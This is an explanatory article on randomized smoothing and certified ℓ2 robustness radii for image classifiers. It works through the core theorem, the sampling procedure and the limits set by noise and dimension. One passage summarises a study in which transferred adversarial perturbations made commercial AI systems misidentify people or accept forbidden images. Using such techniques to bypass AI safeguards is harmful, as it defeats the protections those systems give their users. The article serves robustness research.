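# Partition-based randomized smoothing and the size of certified robustness radii

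## What does a certified radius promise?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an image cannot alter the label a classifier gives it. The method makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The certified radius is the size of the change that this label can provably withstand, and it is larger when the count is more one-sided. The radius tends to be small for photographs. Partition-based randomized smoothing tries to enlarge it by dividing the image's pixels into groups.

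### Perturbations and their length

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour image. These numbers run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get pixel values between 0 and 1. An image with d pixel values is then a vector x with d entries, and a classifier is a function f that assigns each such vector a label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list.

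An adversarial perturbation is a vector δ chosen so that x + δ looks like x to a person but f(x + δ) differs from f(x). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could change a deep network's prediction. They searched for perturbations that most increased a network's error, and found that the same perturbation could cause errors in a second network trained on different data.

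The ℓ2 norm, written ‖δ‖₂, measures the size of a perturbation δ as its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Consider an image with four pixel values, x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), and a classifier that computes the score x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ and outputs "A" when the score is negative and "B" otherwise. The score is −0.1, so the label is A. Adding δ = (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03), which has ℓ2 norm √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06, raises the score by 0.12 to 0.02 and flips the label to B. A perturbation of the same length on the first pixel alone, (0.06, 0, 0, 0), raises the score only to −0.04, so the label stays A. For a classifier this simple, we can calculate the exact distance from x to the nearest point with the other label by dividing the size of the score, 0.1, by the length of the weight vector (1, −1, 1, −1), which is 2. The distance is 0.1/2 = 0.05, so no perturbation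 shorter than that can flip the label.

Real images have thousands of pixel values, so an attacker can change the score a lot by changing each value slightly. With 3,072 values and weights of magnitude 1, a shift of 0.03 in each value can move the score by about 92. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this accumulation of small changes is the main cause of adversarial perturbations, and that deep networks are vulnerable to it because they behave largely linearly. Their attack shifts every pixel value by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the error. On one photograph, shifting each value by a single step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a large network of the time.

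Later theory suggests that the weakness does not come from training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks with random weights typically have a label-changing perturbation of length on the order of ‖x‖₂/√d. The total length of this change, across the whole image, is roughly one typical pixel value, and a single step of gradient descent finds it. The proof covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, so it does not give a perturbation size for any network in use.

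In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, with a technique about ten years old. They computed perturbations on publicly available models and then submitted the altered images to the commercial systems. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or accept forbidden images, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

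### From tested defences to certified ones

A defender can train the network on adversarial examples, clean the input or try to detect tampering, and then run the known attacks to see whether any still works. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call such defences empirical. A failed attack proves very little, because a better search may find a harmful perturbation that the first one missed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, so a standard test is unlikely to settle whether a defence works.

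An attack gives a lower bound on a model's worst-case error, because it exhibits some errors. A certificate gives an upper bound, which no attack of the stated kind can exceed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) proposed such certificates as a way to end the arms race between attacks and defenses. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the paper proved that an attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 0.1 cannot push the error above 35%. The error on unaltered digits was 4.2%. Some of the gap between these figures may be real vulnerability and some may be slack in the proof, and the certificate alone does not separate the two.

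That proof works through the weights of a network with one hidden layer. Randomized smoothing needs no access to the weights, and in 2019 it was, according to Cohen and colleagues, the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size photographs. The method builds a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. The label g(x) is the one that f gives most often to noisy copies of x, each made by adding a random draw of Gaussian noise to x. A certified radius at x is a number R such that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R. A short formula gives R from the strength of the noise and the share of noisy copies that f labels g(x).

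R is a safe distance but not necessarily the largest one, so the nearest image with a different label may lie well beyond it. Nobody can compute a neural network's vote share exactly, so the procedure estimates it from a finite sample of noisy copies, which gives each certificate a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues cap that chance at 0.1%, which allows up to ten false certificates on average over 10,000 images. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on networks with deterministic certificates, describes even this rate as too high for security-critical uses. The rate hardly matters for measuring progress on a benchmark, because ordinary misclassifications far outnumber false certificates.

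When the vote is too close to call, the procedure abstains and returns no label. On ImageNet, with light noise, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just short of the certified radius, which may bring the vote close to a tie and make the procedure abstain often, even though the true majority label has not changed.

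Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Wrong labels and abstentions count against it, and it cannot rise as r grows. Using the best noise level for each radius, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0.

### How large is a radius of 0.5?

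The answer depends on the number of pixel values. Most tests use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, with 10,000 set aside for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet contains more than 14 million photographs. The standard classification task uses 1,000 of its categories, and classifiers commonly take a 224×224-pixel crop as input.

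A perturbation of length r that spreads evenly over d pixel values changes each of them by r/√d. For r = 0.5 this gives:

| Dataset | Image size | Pixel values (d) | Change to each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 4.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet | 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 0.33/255 |

On ImageNet, a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over all 150,528 values changes each by a third of a storage step, less than an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. An attacker who has to submit such a file could change at most 16,256 values, about a ninth of the total, by one step each and stay below 0.5. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a more concentrated perturbation, of length 1.0, could move a single pixel value across its whole range, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

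These lengths are modest compared with those of actual attacks. A change of one storage step in every value, which was enough to fool GoogLeNet, has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5 on a 224×224 image. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 steps per value in their main experiments, which can amount to a norm of 12 on an image of that size. A certified radius of 0.5 on ImageNet therefore guarantees that many invisible changes won't alter the prediction, but it doesn't cover others that are just as hard to see.

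### What the promise leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security", partly because radii are small but mainly because people misread what a certificate measures. A certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and the label at the centre may be wrong, yet papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Their extreme case is a useless classifier that returns the same label for every input with a vote share of 75%, and so gets a certificate everywhere.

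An image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certified radius. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made a smoothed classifier mislabel an altered photograph with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. The original's certificate still held, because the alteration was larger than its radius. But anyone who treated a larger radius as a sign that an image was trustworthy would have trusted the altered one. Certified radii can also help attackers by showing them where searching is pointless. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) describes an attack that uses radii this way and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10% compared with similar attacks. Cullen and colleagues therefore want certificates withheld from anyone without trusted access to the model.

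Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or shifting it sideways by two pixels can fall outside the guarantee, because it can change many pixel values by large amounts. The ℓ2 norm of the difference can then far exceed any radius in the tables above, even though a person still sees the same object. If an attacker limits the change to each value rather than the total ℓ2 norm, the guarantee covers changes of only up to r/√d per value, as listed in the last column of the table. The guarantee also does not cover tampering with the training data.

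The certificate holds for the smoothed classifier g, not for the base classifier f. If an operator certifies images by smoothing but answers users with a single run of f to save time, those answers have no guarantee. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), which applies smoothing to models that predict numbers, describes this as a key limitation and notes that smoothing does not help where the output must match that of the original model, as in physics simulations.

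Cullen and colleagues grant that the guarantee does not depend on the method of attack, and this is the main premise of a reply to these objections. If an attacker cannot change an image by more than some length ε, and the image that arrives has a certified radius above ε, then the original lies within that radius and has the same label, so any attack has failed to change the label. Within the threat model (the assumed limits on what an attacker can do), this ends the cycle of defence and stronger attack, which no empirical defence can do. The label may still be wrong for ordinary reasons, as with any classifier. The more serious objection is that real attackers need not stay within ε. A larger radius partly answers this because the proof then covers more attackers, but it does little about rotations.

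Two proposals from 2024 aim to certify that larger ℓ2 radius for the full image by partitioning it, which means dividing its pixels into non-overlapping groups that together cover it. Both address the problem that noise strong enough to certify a large radius also ruins a high-dimensional image for the base classifier. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split the image into two sub-images and smooth each one separately (DRS). Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, keep the image whole and replace each pixel of a noisy copy with the mean of its group (PPRS).

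## How does random noise produce a certified radius?

The definition of the smoothed classifier covers every noisy copy that the noise could produce, weighted by how likely each one is. Let ε be a noise vector with one entry per pixel value, where each entry is an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The usual shorthand is ε ~ N(0, σ²I). For an image x and a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns

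g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c).

The base classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one per label. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x, and g(x) is the label whose region holds the largest share of the cloud. The operator chooses σ in advance and uses the same value for every image.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. A typical noise vector has length σ√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224×224 colour image at σ = 0.5, that is about 194, while the certified radii at this noise level are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the noise as drowning out the perturbation.

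### The formula

Let A be the label g(x), let p_A be its probability on a noisy copy of x, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, the most likely of the other labels. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the cut-off below which that share of draws falls. Half of all draws fall below the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. About 84% fall below 1, which is one standard deviation above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. As the probability approaches 1, the cut-off grows without limit.

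All the labels other than A share a probability of 1 − p_A, so p_B can be no larger than that. The bell curve is symmetric, which makes Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) equal to −Φ⁻¹(p_A). Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B therefore gives the shorter formula

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

At σ = 0.5 it yields these radii:

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
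| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

The shorter formula can certify a smaller radius than the full one. If A has 60% of the vote and no other label has more than 10%, the full formula gives 0.38 and the shorter one 0.13. Cohen and colleagues observed that in practice the votes A loses tend to go to a single runner-up, so the shorter formula gives nearly the same radius, and it uses only one probability.

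The theorem assumes nothing about f, and the proof never looks inside it.

### Why the formula holds

If an attacker replaces x by x + δ, the smoothed classifier votes over copies of the form x + δ + ε. This shifts the centre of the cloud by δ but leaves its shape and the regions of f unchanged. The proof bounds how much of the cloud this shift can move out of region A.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains the result by the overlap between two nearby Gaussian clouds, which means that a label with a large lead in one must keep its lead in the other. At σ = 0.5 and a shift of 0.5, the two clouds have 62% of their mass in common, however many pixel values the image has. The share of A can therefore drop by at most 38 percentage points, so a label with 99% of the vote keeps at least 61%. This estimate is crude because it assumes that region A could lose all the mass the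 shift removes while holding 99% of the original cloud. The true worst case is a drop to 91%, but finding it takes a more careful argument.

Consider all base classifiers that give A a share p_A of the cloud around x, and look for the one whose share falls furthest when the cloud moves to x + δ. To construct it, we have to fill region A with points until it holds p_A of the original cloud, while letting it hold as little as possible of the shifted one. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) treats this as a knapsack problem, in which the best strategy is to take the best bargains first. A bargain here is a point z where the shifted cloud is thin relative to the original one. The ratio of the two densities at z is

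exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) ),

where δ·(z − x) is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Only this dot product depends on z, and it measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The best bargains are the points furthest back, on the side away from the shift. Taking them in order fills up everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Such a region is called a half-space.

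No other region does worse than this half-space. Let H be the half-space, and let T be any other classifier's A-region that holds at least as much of the original cloud. Without the part they share, what is left of T still holds at least as much of the original cloud as what is left of H. The leftover part of T lies outside H, where the density ratio is above some value t, and the leftover part of H lies where the ratio is at most t. Moving the cloud therefore multiplies the leftover mass of T by at least t and that of H by at most t, so T holds at least as much of the shifted cloud as H.

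This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. They showed that the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced an observation compares the density ratio with a threshold. In smoothing, the two distributions are those of the noisy inputs around x and x + δ, and the worst base classifier is the one that best tells them apart.

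The rest takes place on a single line. Along any one direction, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, regardless of d. For the half-space to hold a share p_A of the original cloud, its boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖₂. Measured in standard deviations, the distance that remains is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ. So for every base classifier,

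share of A at x + δ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

The right-hand side is above 1/2 exactly when the expression inside Φ is positive, which gives the short formula ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the worst-case boundary is 1.16 away from x. A perturbation of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 91% of the vote, and one of length 1.0 leaves it with at least 63%. At 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so A is no longer guaranteed a majority.

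The full formula also uses a bound on the runner-up's share. By the same reasoning, with the half-space on the opposite side, that share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Label A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ exceeds Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ, and solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives R. The factor of 1/2 appears because A's share may fall while the runner-up's rises.

An attacker can force abstentions just inside R. To rule these out, an operator can require A to keep more than some share τ of the vote, with τ above one half. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* includes such a threshold in its definition of the radius. Solving the inequality for the share of A with this threshold gives a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). For τ = 0.6 in the example above, the radius shrinks from 1.16 to 1.04.

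### Why the vote share cannot certify more

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their bound is tight. For any perturbation δ longer than R, there is a base classifier, such as the half-space from the proof, that has exactly the observed probabilities at x but whose smoothed label changes at x + δ. Someone who knows only p_A and p_B cannot rule out that f is this half-space, and so cannot certify a larger radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains more generally that the worst case depends on the function only through its smoothed value at x, so any two functions with the same value there have the same bound.

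For some classifiers, the bound equals the exact distance to the nearest change of label. The four-pixel classifier described earlier, which labels an image by the sign of x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, has a flat boundary at distance 0.05 from the example image. At σ = 0.05, 84% of noisy copies keep the label A, and the formula gives 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. At σ = 0.5, only 54% keep it, and the formula gives 0.5 × 0.1, also 0.05. The radius stays the same because the fall in vote share offsets the increase in σ.

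When the decision boundary is curved, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true radius. Cohen and colleagues construct an example with a single input value. To put numbers on it, let f return "no" for inputs between −0.613 and 0.613 and "yes" everywhere else, and let σ = 1. At x = 0, about 54% of noisy copies land outside the interval, so g returns "yes" with a certified radius of 0.1. Moving x in either direction only makes "yes" more common, so no perturbation can change the label. The true radius is therefore infinite, but this can't be determined from the 54% alone.

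The radius is tight only given the vote share, so a method that measures something else about f may be able to certify a larger one. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, mention earlier work that uses gradient information to enlarge the radius. The other way to get a larger radius is to keep the same formula and increase p_A at the same σ.

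### The looser bound from differential privacy

The first guarantee for this kind of vote came from research on privacy. Differential privacy protects individual records in a database by adding enough noise to a computation that changing one record barely alters the distribution of the results. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. With enough noise, a small change to the pixels cannot change the label probabilities much.

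Their bound works with two numbers, β and γ. For any two images x and x′ within a distance L of each other, the noise must ensure that every set of outputs S satisfies

P(output for x is in S) ≤ e^β · P(output for x′ is in S) + γ.

Gaussian noise achieves this for β up to 1 if σ = L√(2 ln(1.25/γ))/β. No perturbation of length up to L can then change the label if p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β)γ. The certified radius is the largest L for which some choice of β and γ meets this condition.

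At σ = 0.5, with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the best choice gives a radius of about 0.28, while the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 1.16. With probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, the two radii are about 0.12 and 0.42. The classifier is equally robust in both calculations, and the certified radius is larger only because the proof is better. Even with the weaker proof, Lecuyer and colleagues obtained the first certificates for a large ImageNet network, with a certified accuracy of 60% at radius 0.1.

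According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), an analysis based on Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, narrowed the gap before the hypothesis-testing argument closed it. Hadi Salman and others then derived the same radius in 2019 by showing that Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the input moves. The input must therefore move at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A) before this value falls from Φ⁻¹(p_A) to zero, where the vote is tied.

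The first bound fell short because its definition of privacy uses two numbers, which describe the overlap of the clouds only roughly. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) recovered the exact formula from a newer definition, f-differential privacy, which keeps the full curve of how well any test can tell the clouds apart.

### From the formula to a procedure

The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues estimates p_A from a sample in four steps:

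1. Make a small number of noisy copies (100 in their experiments), run f on each, and take the most common label as the guess for A.
2. Make a large number of new noisy copies (100,000) and count how many of them f labels A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α. They set α to 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above 1/2, return the label A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

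In the second step, the classifier either labels each copy A or doesn't, independently of the others, so the number of A labels follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. The usual lower bound on p_A from such a count is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of exactly α.

Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 copies vote for A at σ = 0.5. The lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius is about 1.145, slightly less than the 1.16 for a true share of 0.99. The same observed share from only 100 copies gives a lower bound of 0.911 and a radius of 0.67. The sample size also limits the radius when the vote is unanimous. A label with 50,400 of 100,000 votes has a majority in the sample, but its lower bound is about 0.499, so the procedure abstains.

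The two samples have to be separate. As Fischer and colleagues note, choosing the label and testing it on the same copies would introduce a selection bias, since the most frequent label in a sample may owe its lead partly to chance. With fresh copies, a wrong guess in the first step usually leads only to an abstention. A label that is not the true majority label has p_A of at most 1/2, so any lower bound above 1/2 would be false, which happens with probability at most α.

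An operator who needs a label but no radius can use a procedure that takes less computation. It draws one sample of noisy copies, compares the counts of the two most common labels, and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced such an uneven split. If 100 copies divide between two labels, then at α = 0.001 the procedure returns the leading label if it has at least 67 copies and abstains otherwise.

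*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary and proposes an optimal replacement that uses extra randomness. It also replaces the fixed sample size with confidence sequences, which stay valid as the sample grows.

Mistakes are easy to make at this stage, and they can invalidate the radius even when the theorem is correct. *AuditVotes*, an earlier method, discards some noisy copies before the vote. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) found that the released AuditVotes code for images divides the votes for A by the number of copies retained, although the half-space argument applies to the share among all copies. Suppose such a method discards 40,000 of 100,000 copies, and 54,000 of the remaining 60,000 vote for A. Ignoring sampling error,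 A's share among retained copies is 0.9, which would give a radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5. Among all copies, A's share is 0.54 and any other label's is at most 0.06, so the full formula gives a radius of only 0.41.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real programs round their numbers, which can make a certificate false. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a simple case in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.8. They used the same weakness to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their corrected procedure runs almost as fast as standard smoothing on images with a fixed set of pixel values. It also gave very similar certificates for the image classifiers they tested, so the problem seems to matter more for deliberately constructed classifiers than for ordinary ones.

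### The base classifier can be any fixed function of the noisy copy

The proof requires only that f turn a noisy copy into a label, so the theorem also applies if f first cleans up the noisy image with a step D and then classifies the result. The procedure counts the votes of this combined rule and uses the same formula for R, so any benefit from the cleaning comes through a larger p_A.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, used this fact to certify existing classifiers without retraining them. Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, which makes p_A small, so the team put a trained denoiser in front of the classifier and treated the pair as a new base classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise notes that the certificate remains valid. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender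 added. It does not have to find or remove the attacker's perturbation, as many earlier cleaning defences tried to do before stronger attacks broke them. A poor denoiser lowers the radius or produces the wrong label, but it cannot make a certificate false.

Averaging pixels is a cleaning step of this kind. In an argument about image resolution, Cohen and colleagues used a base classifier that averages each 2×2 square of pixels in a noisy copy. Goli and Farnia average larger groups. If the groups are the same for every image, their method needs no new theorem, and its certified radius for the full image is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

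Rescaling an image before adding noise changes the units of the certified radius. Most image classifiers standardise their input by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is about 0.2 in each colour channel. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies every distance by five, so a radius of 1.0 certified after standardising protects against a change of only 0.2 in the original pixel values. Cohen and colleagues therefore add the noise first and standardise afterwards, except when a comparison with another method requires the reverse order.

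The rule must also be fixed, meaning that it cannot use the clean input again once the noise has been added. Lecuyer and colleagues require that no network connection carry information from before the noise layer to a point after it. If a "denoiser" kept a copy of the original input and returned it in place of every noisy copy, the vote would be unanimous, p_A would equal 1, and the formula would give an infinite radius. But g would simply be the undefended classifier f. The proof fails at its first step because the attacker's input x + δ changes the rule as well as the centre of the cloud, so the regions no longer stay in place.

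A method can look at the input a second time if it adds fresh noise. Lyu and colleagues worked out that two looks with noise levels σ₁ and σ₂ count as a single look with a noise level of 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). To match one look at σ = 0.5, two equally noisy looks need σ of about 0.71 each. The same formula holds even if the second look depends on the result of the first.

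## Why does the radius stay small?

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is proportional to σ, which the operator can choose freely, and it grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Yet on ImageNet in 2019, Cohen and colleagues could certify a radius of 3.0 for only 12% of images. The most obvious reason is that base classifiers make more mistakes as the noise gets stronger. The certification procedure also keeps the radius small, because it counts a limited number of votes and uses no other information about f. The number of pixel values matters too, but not in the way that many papers state.

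### More noise, less certainty

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white. At σ = 1.0 it is the full range. Images this noisy almost never occur among the clean photographs that networks usually learn from. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a separate network for each noise level, on images with that noise. Training at a different noise level from the one used for certification lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise in training seemed to do more harm than too much.

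In 2019 they obtained these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| σ | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

The column for r = 0 is the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier, which falls from 83% to 47% as the noise increases.

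Stronger noise lowers the share of the vote a label needs for a given radius. For a radius of 0.5, a label needs 97.7% of the vote at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1.0. But fewer images reached that radius at σ = 1.0 than at σ = 0.5, because the votes were much closer.

The last two rows show how doubling the noise level σ changes the certified radius. We rank the images from largest radius to smallest, with misclassified images last. At the 22% mark, the radius is 1.0 at both noise levels, so doubling σ halved Φ⁻¹(p_A), as it would with a flat decision boundary. At the 14% mark, the radius rose from 1.25 to 1.5, but around the 42% mark it fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25. More noise therefore helps only the images that already have large radii, and it helps them only slightly.

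ImageNet shows the same pattern. Raising the noise from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1.0 lowered ordinary accuracy from 57% to 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 37% to 33%. The stronger noise gave higher certified accuracy only at radii of 2.0 and above.

The confidence term also depends on the training method, so the noise alone does not determine these figures. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared several training methods with noise of a slightly different shape. The standard type of certificate covered 18.9% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0 after plain training on noisy images, and 34.2% after a more elaborate method called SmoothMix. On ImageNet, SmoothMix did worse than plain training, with 24.6% against 33.2%.

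### The ceiling on unanimous votes

The zeros in the table come instead from a limit of Cohen and colleagues' procedure, which can't certify a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.25, however good the classifier is. At that noise level, a quarter of the images have a certified radius of at least 0.75, but none reaches 1.0.

Suppose all n noisy copies receive the label A. If the true share of A is p, the chance of such a result is pⁿ. Setting this chance equal to α gives the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, α^(1/n). Even a classifier that returns A for every possible input gets no more than

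R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001 this gives the following ceilings:

| Noisy copies n | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, so the ceiling is 0.46 for σ = 0.12, 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. The zeros in the table begin at the first radius above each ceiling. The opening table of their paper mistakenly attributes the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 on ImageNet to σ = 0.5. That noise level cannot certify a radius of 2.0 with 100,000 copies, and the paper's detailed results list the 19% under σ = 1.0.

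Extra copies increase the maximum radius very little. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and a radius of 5σ takes about 24 million. With 100,000 copies, cutting the failure probability α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

The ceiling directly limits the radius for few images. At σ = 0.5, only 8% of CIFAR-10 images reach a radius of 1.5, so few can be close to the ceiling of 1.91. The ceiling matters more because it affects the choice of σ. A radius of 2.0 requires σ above 0.5, which lowers accuracy on all the other images.

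Sampling also reduces the certified radius when the vote is close and the full formula would certify more than the short one, because the full formula needs a valid upper bound on the share of every other label. The usual approach is to divide α equally among the labels, which on ImageNet leaves each bound a failure probability of one in a million. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) merges the rare labels into groups and divides α among the label groups, usually three to five. It also gives a counterexample to the way earlier work, including *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, divides α. The method does not raise the maximum certifiable radius, because that radius requires a unanimous vote, which leaves no runner-up to bound more tightly.

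### What more pixels do to the guarantee

Several theorems from 2020 and 2021 concern how the certifiable radius changes with d, the number of pixel values, when the radius is measured in an ℓp norm. To compute the ℓp norm of a perturbation, we raise the absolute value of each entry to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root. With p = 2 this is the Euclidean length. Larger values of p give more weight to the largest entries, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value.

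For an input with d values, an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. Covering changes of up to 8/255 in every value of a 224×224 colour image would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, even if all 100,000 votes agreed.

Changing the shape of the noise does not solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) considers a large class of methods that draw the noise for each pixel value independently from the same distribution. For p above 2, it proves that the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). For the ℓ∞ norm, 1/p is zero, so the rate is 1/√d.

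*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound on the noise needed for a given radius. For a given lead in the vote, any noise distribution that protects every base classifier up to an ℓp radius ε, with p above 2, must have a variance of order at least d^(1 − 2/p)ε² in 99% of an image's d pixel values. For the ℓ∞ norm, the standard deviation must therefore grow at least in proportion to ε√d, so the noise obscures the image when d is large enough.

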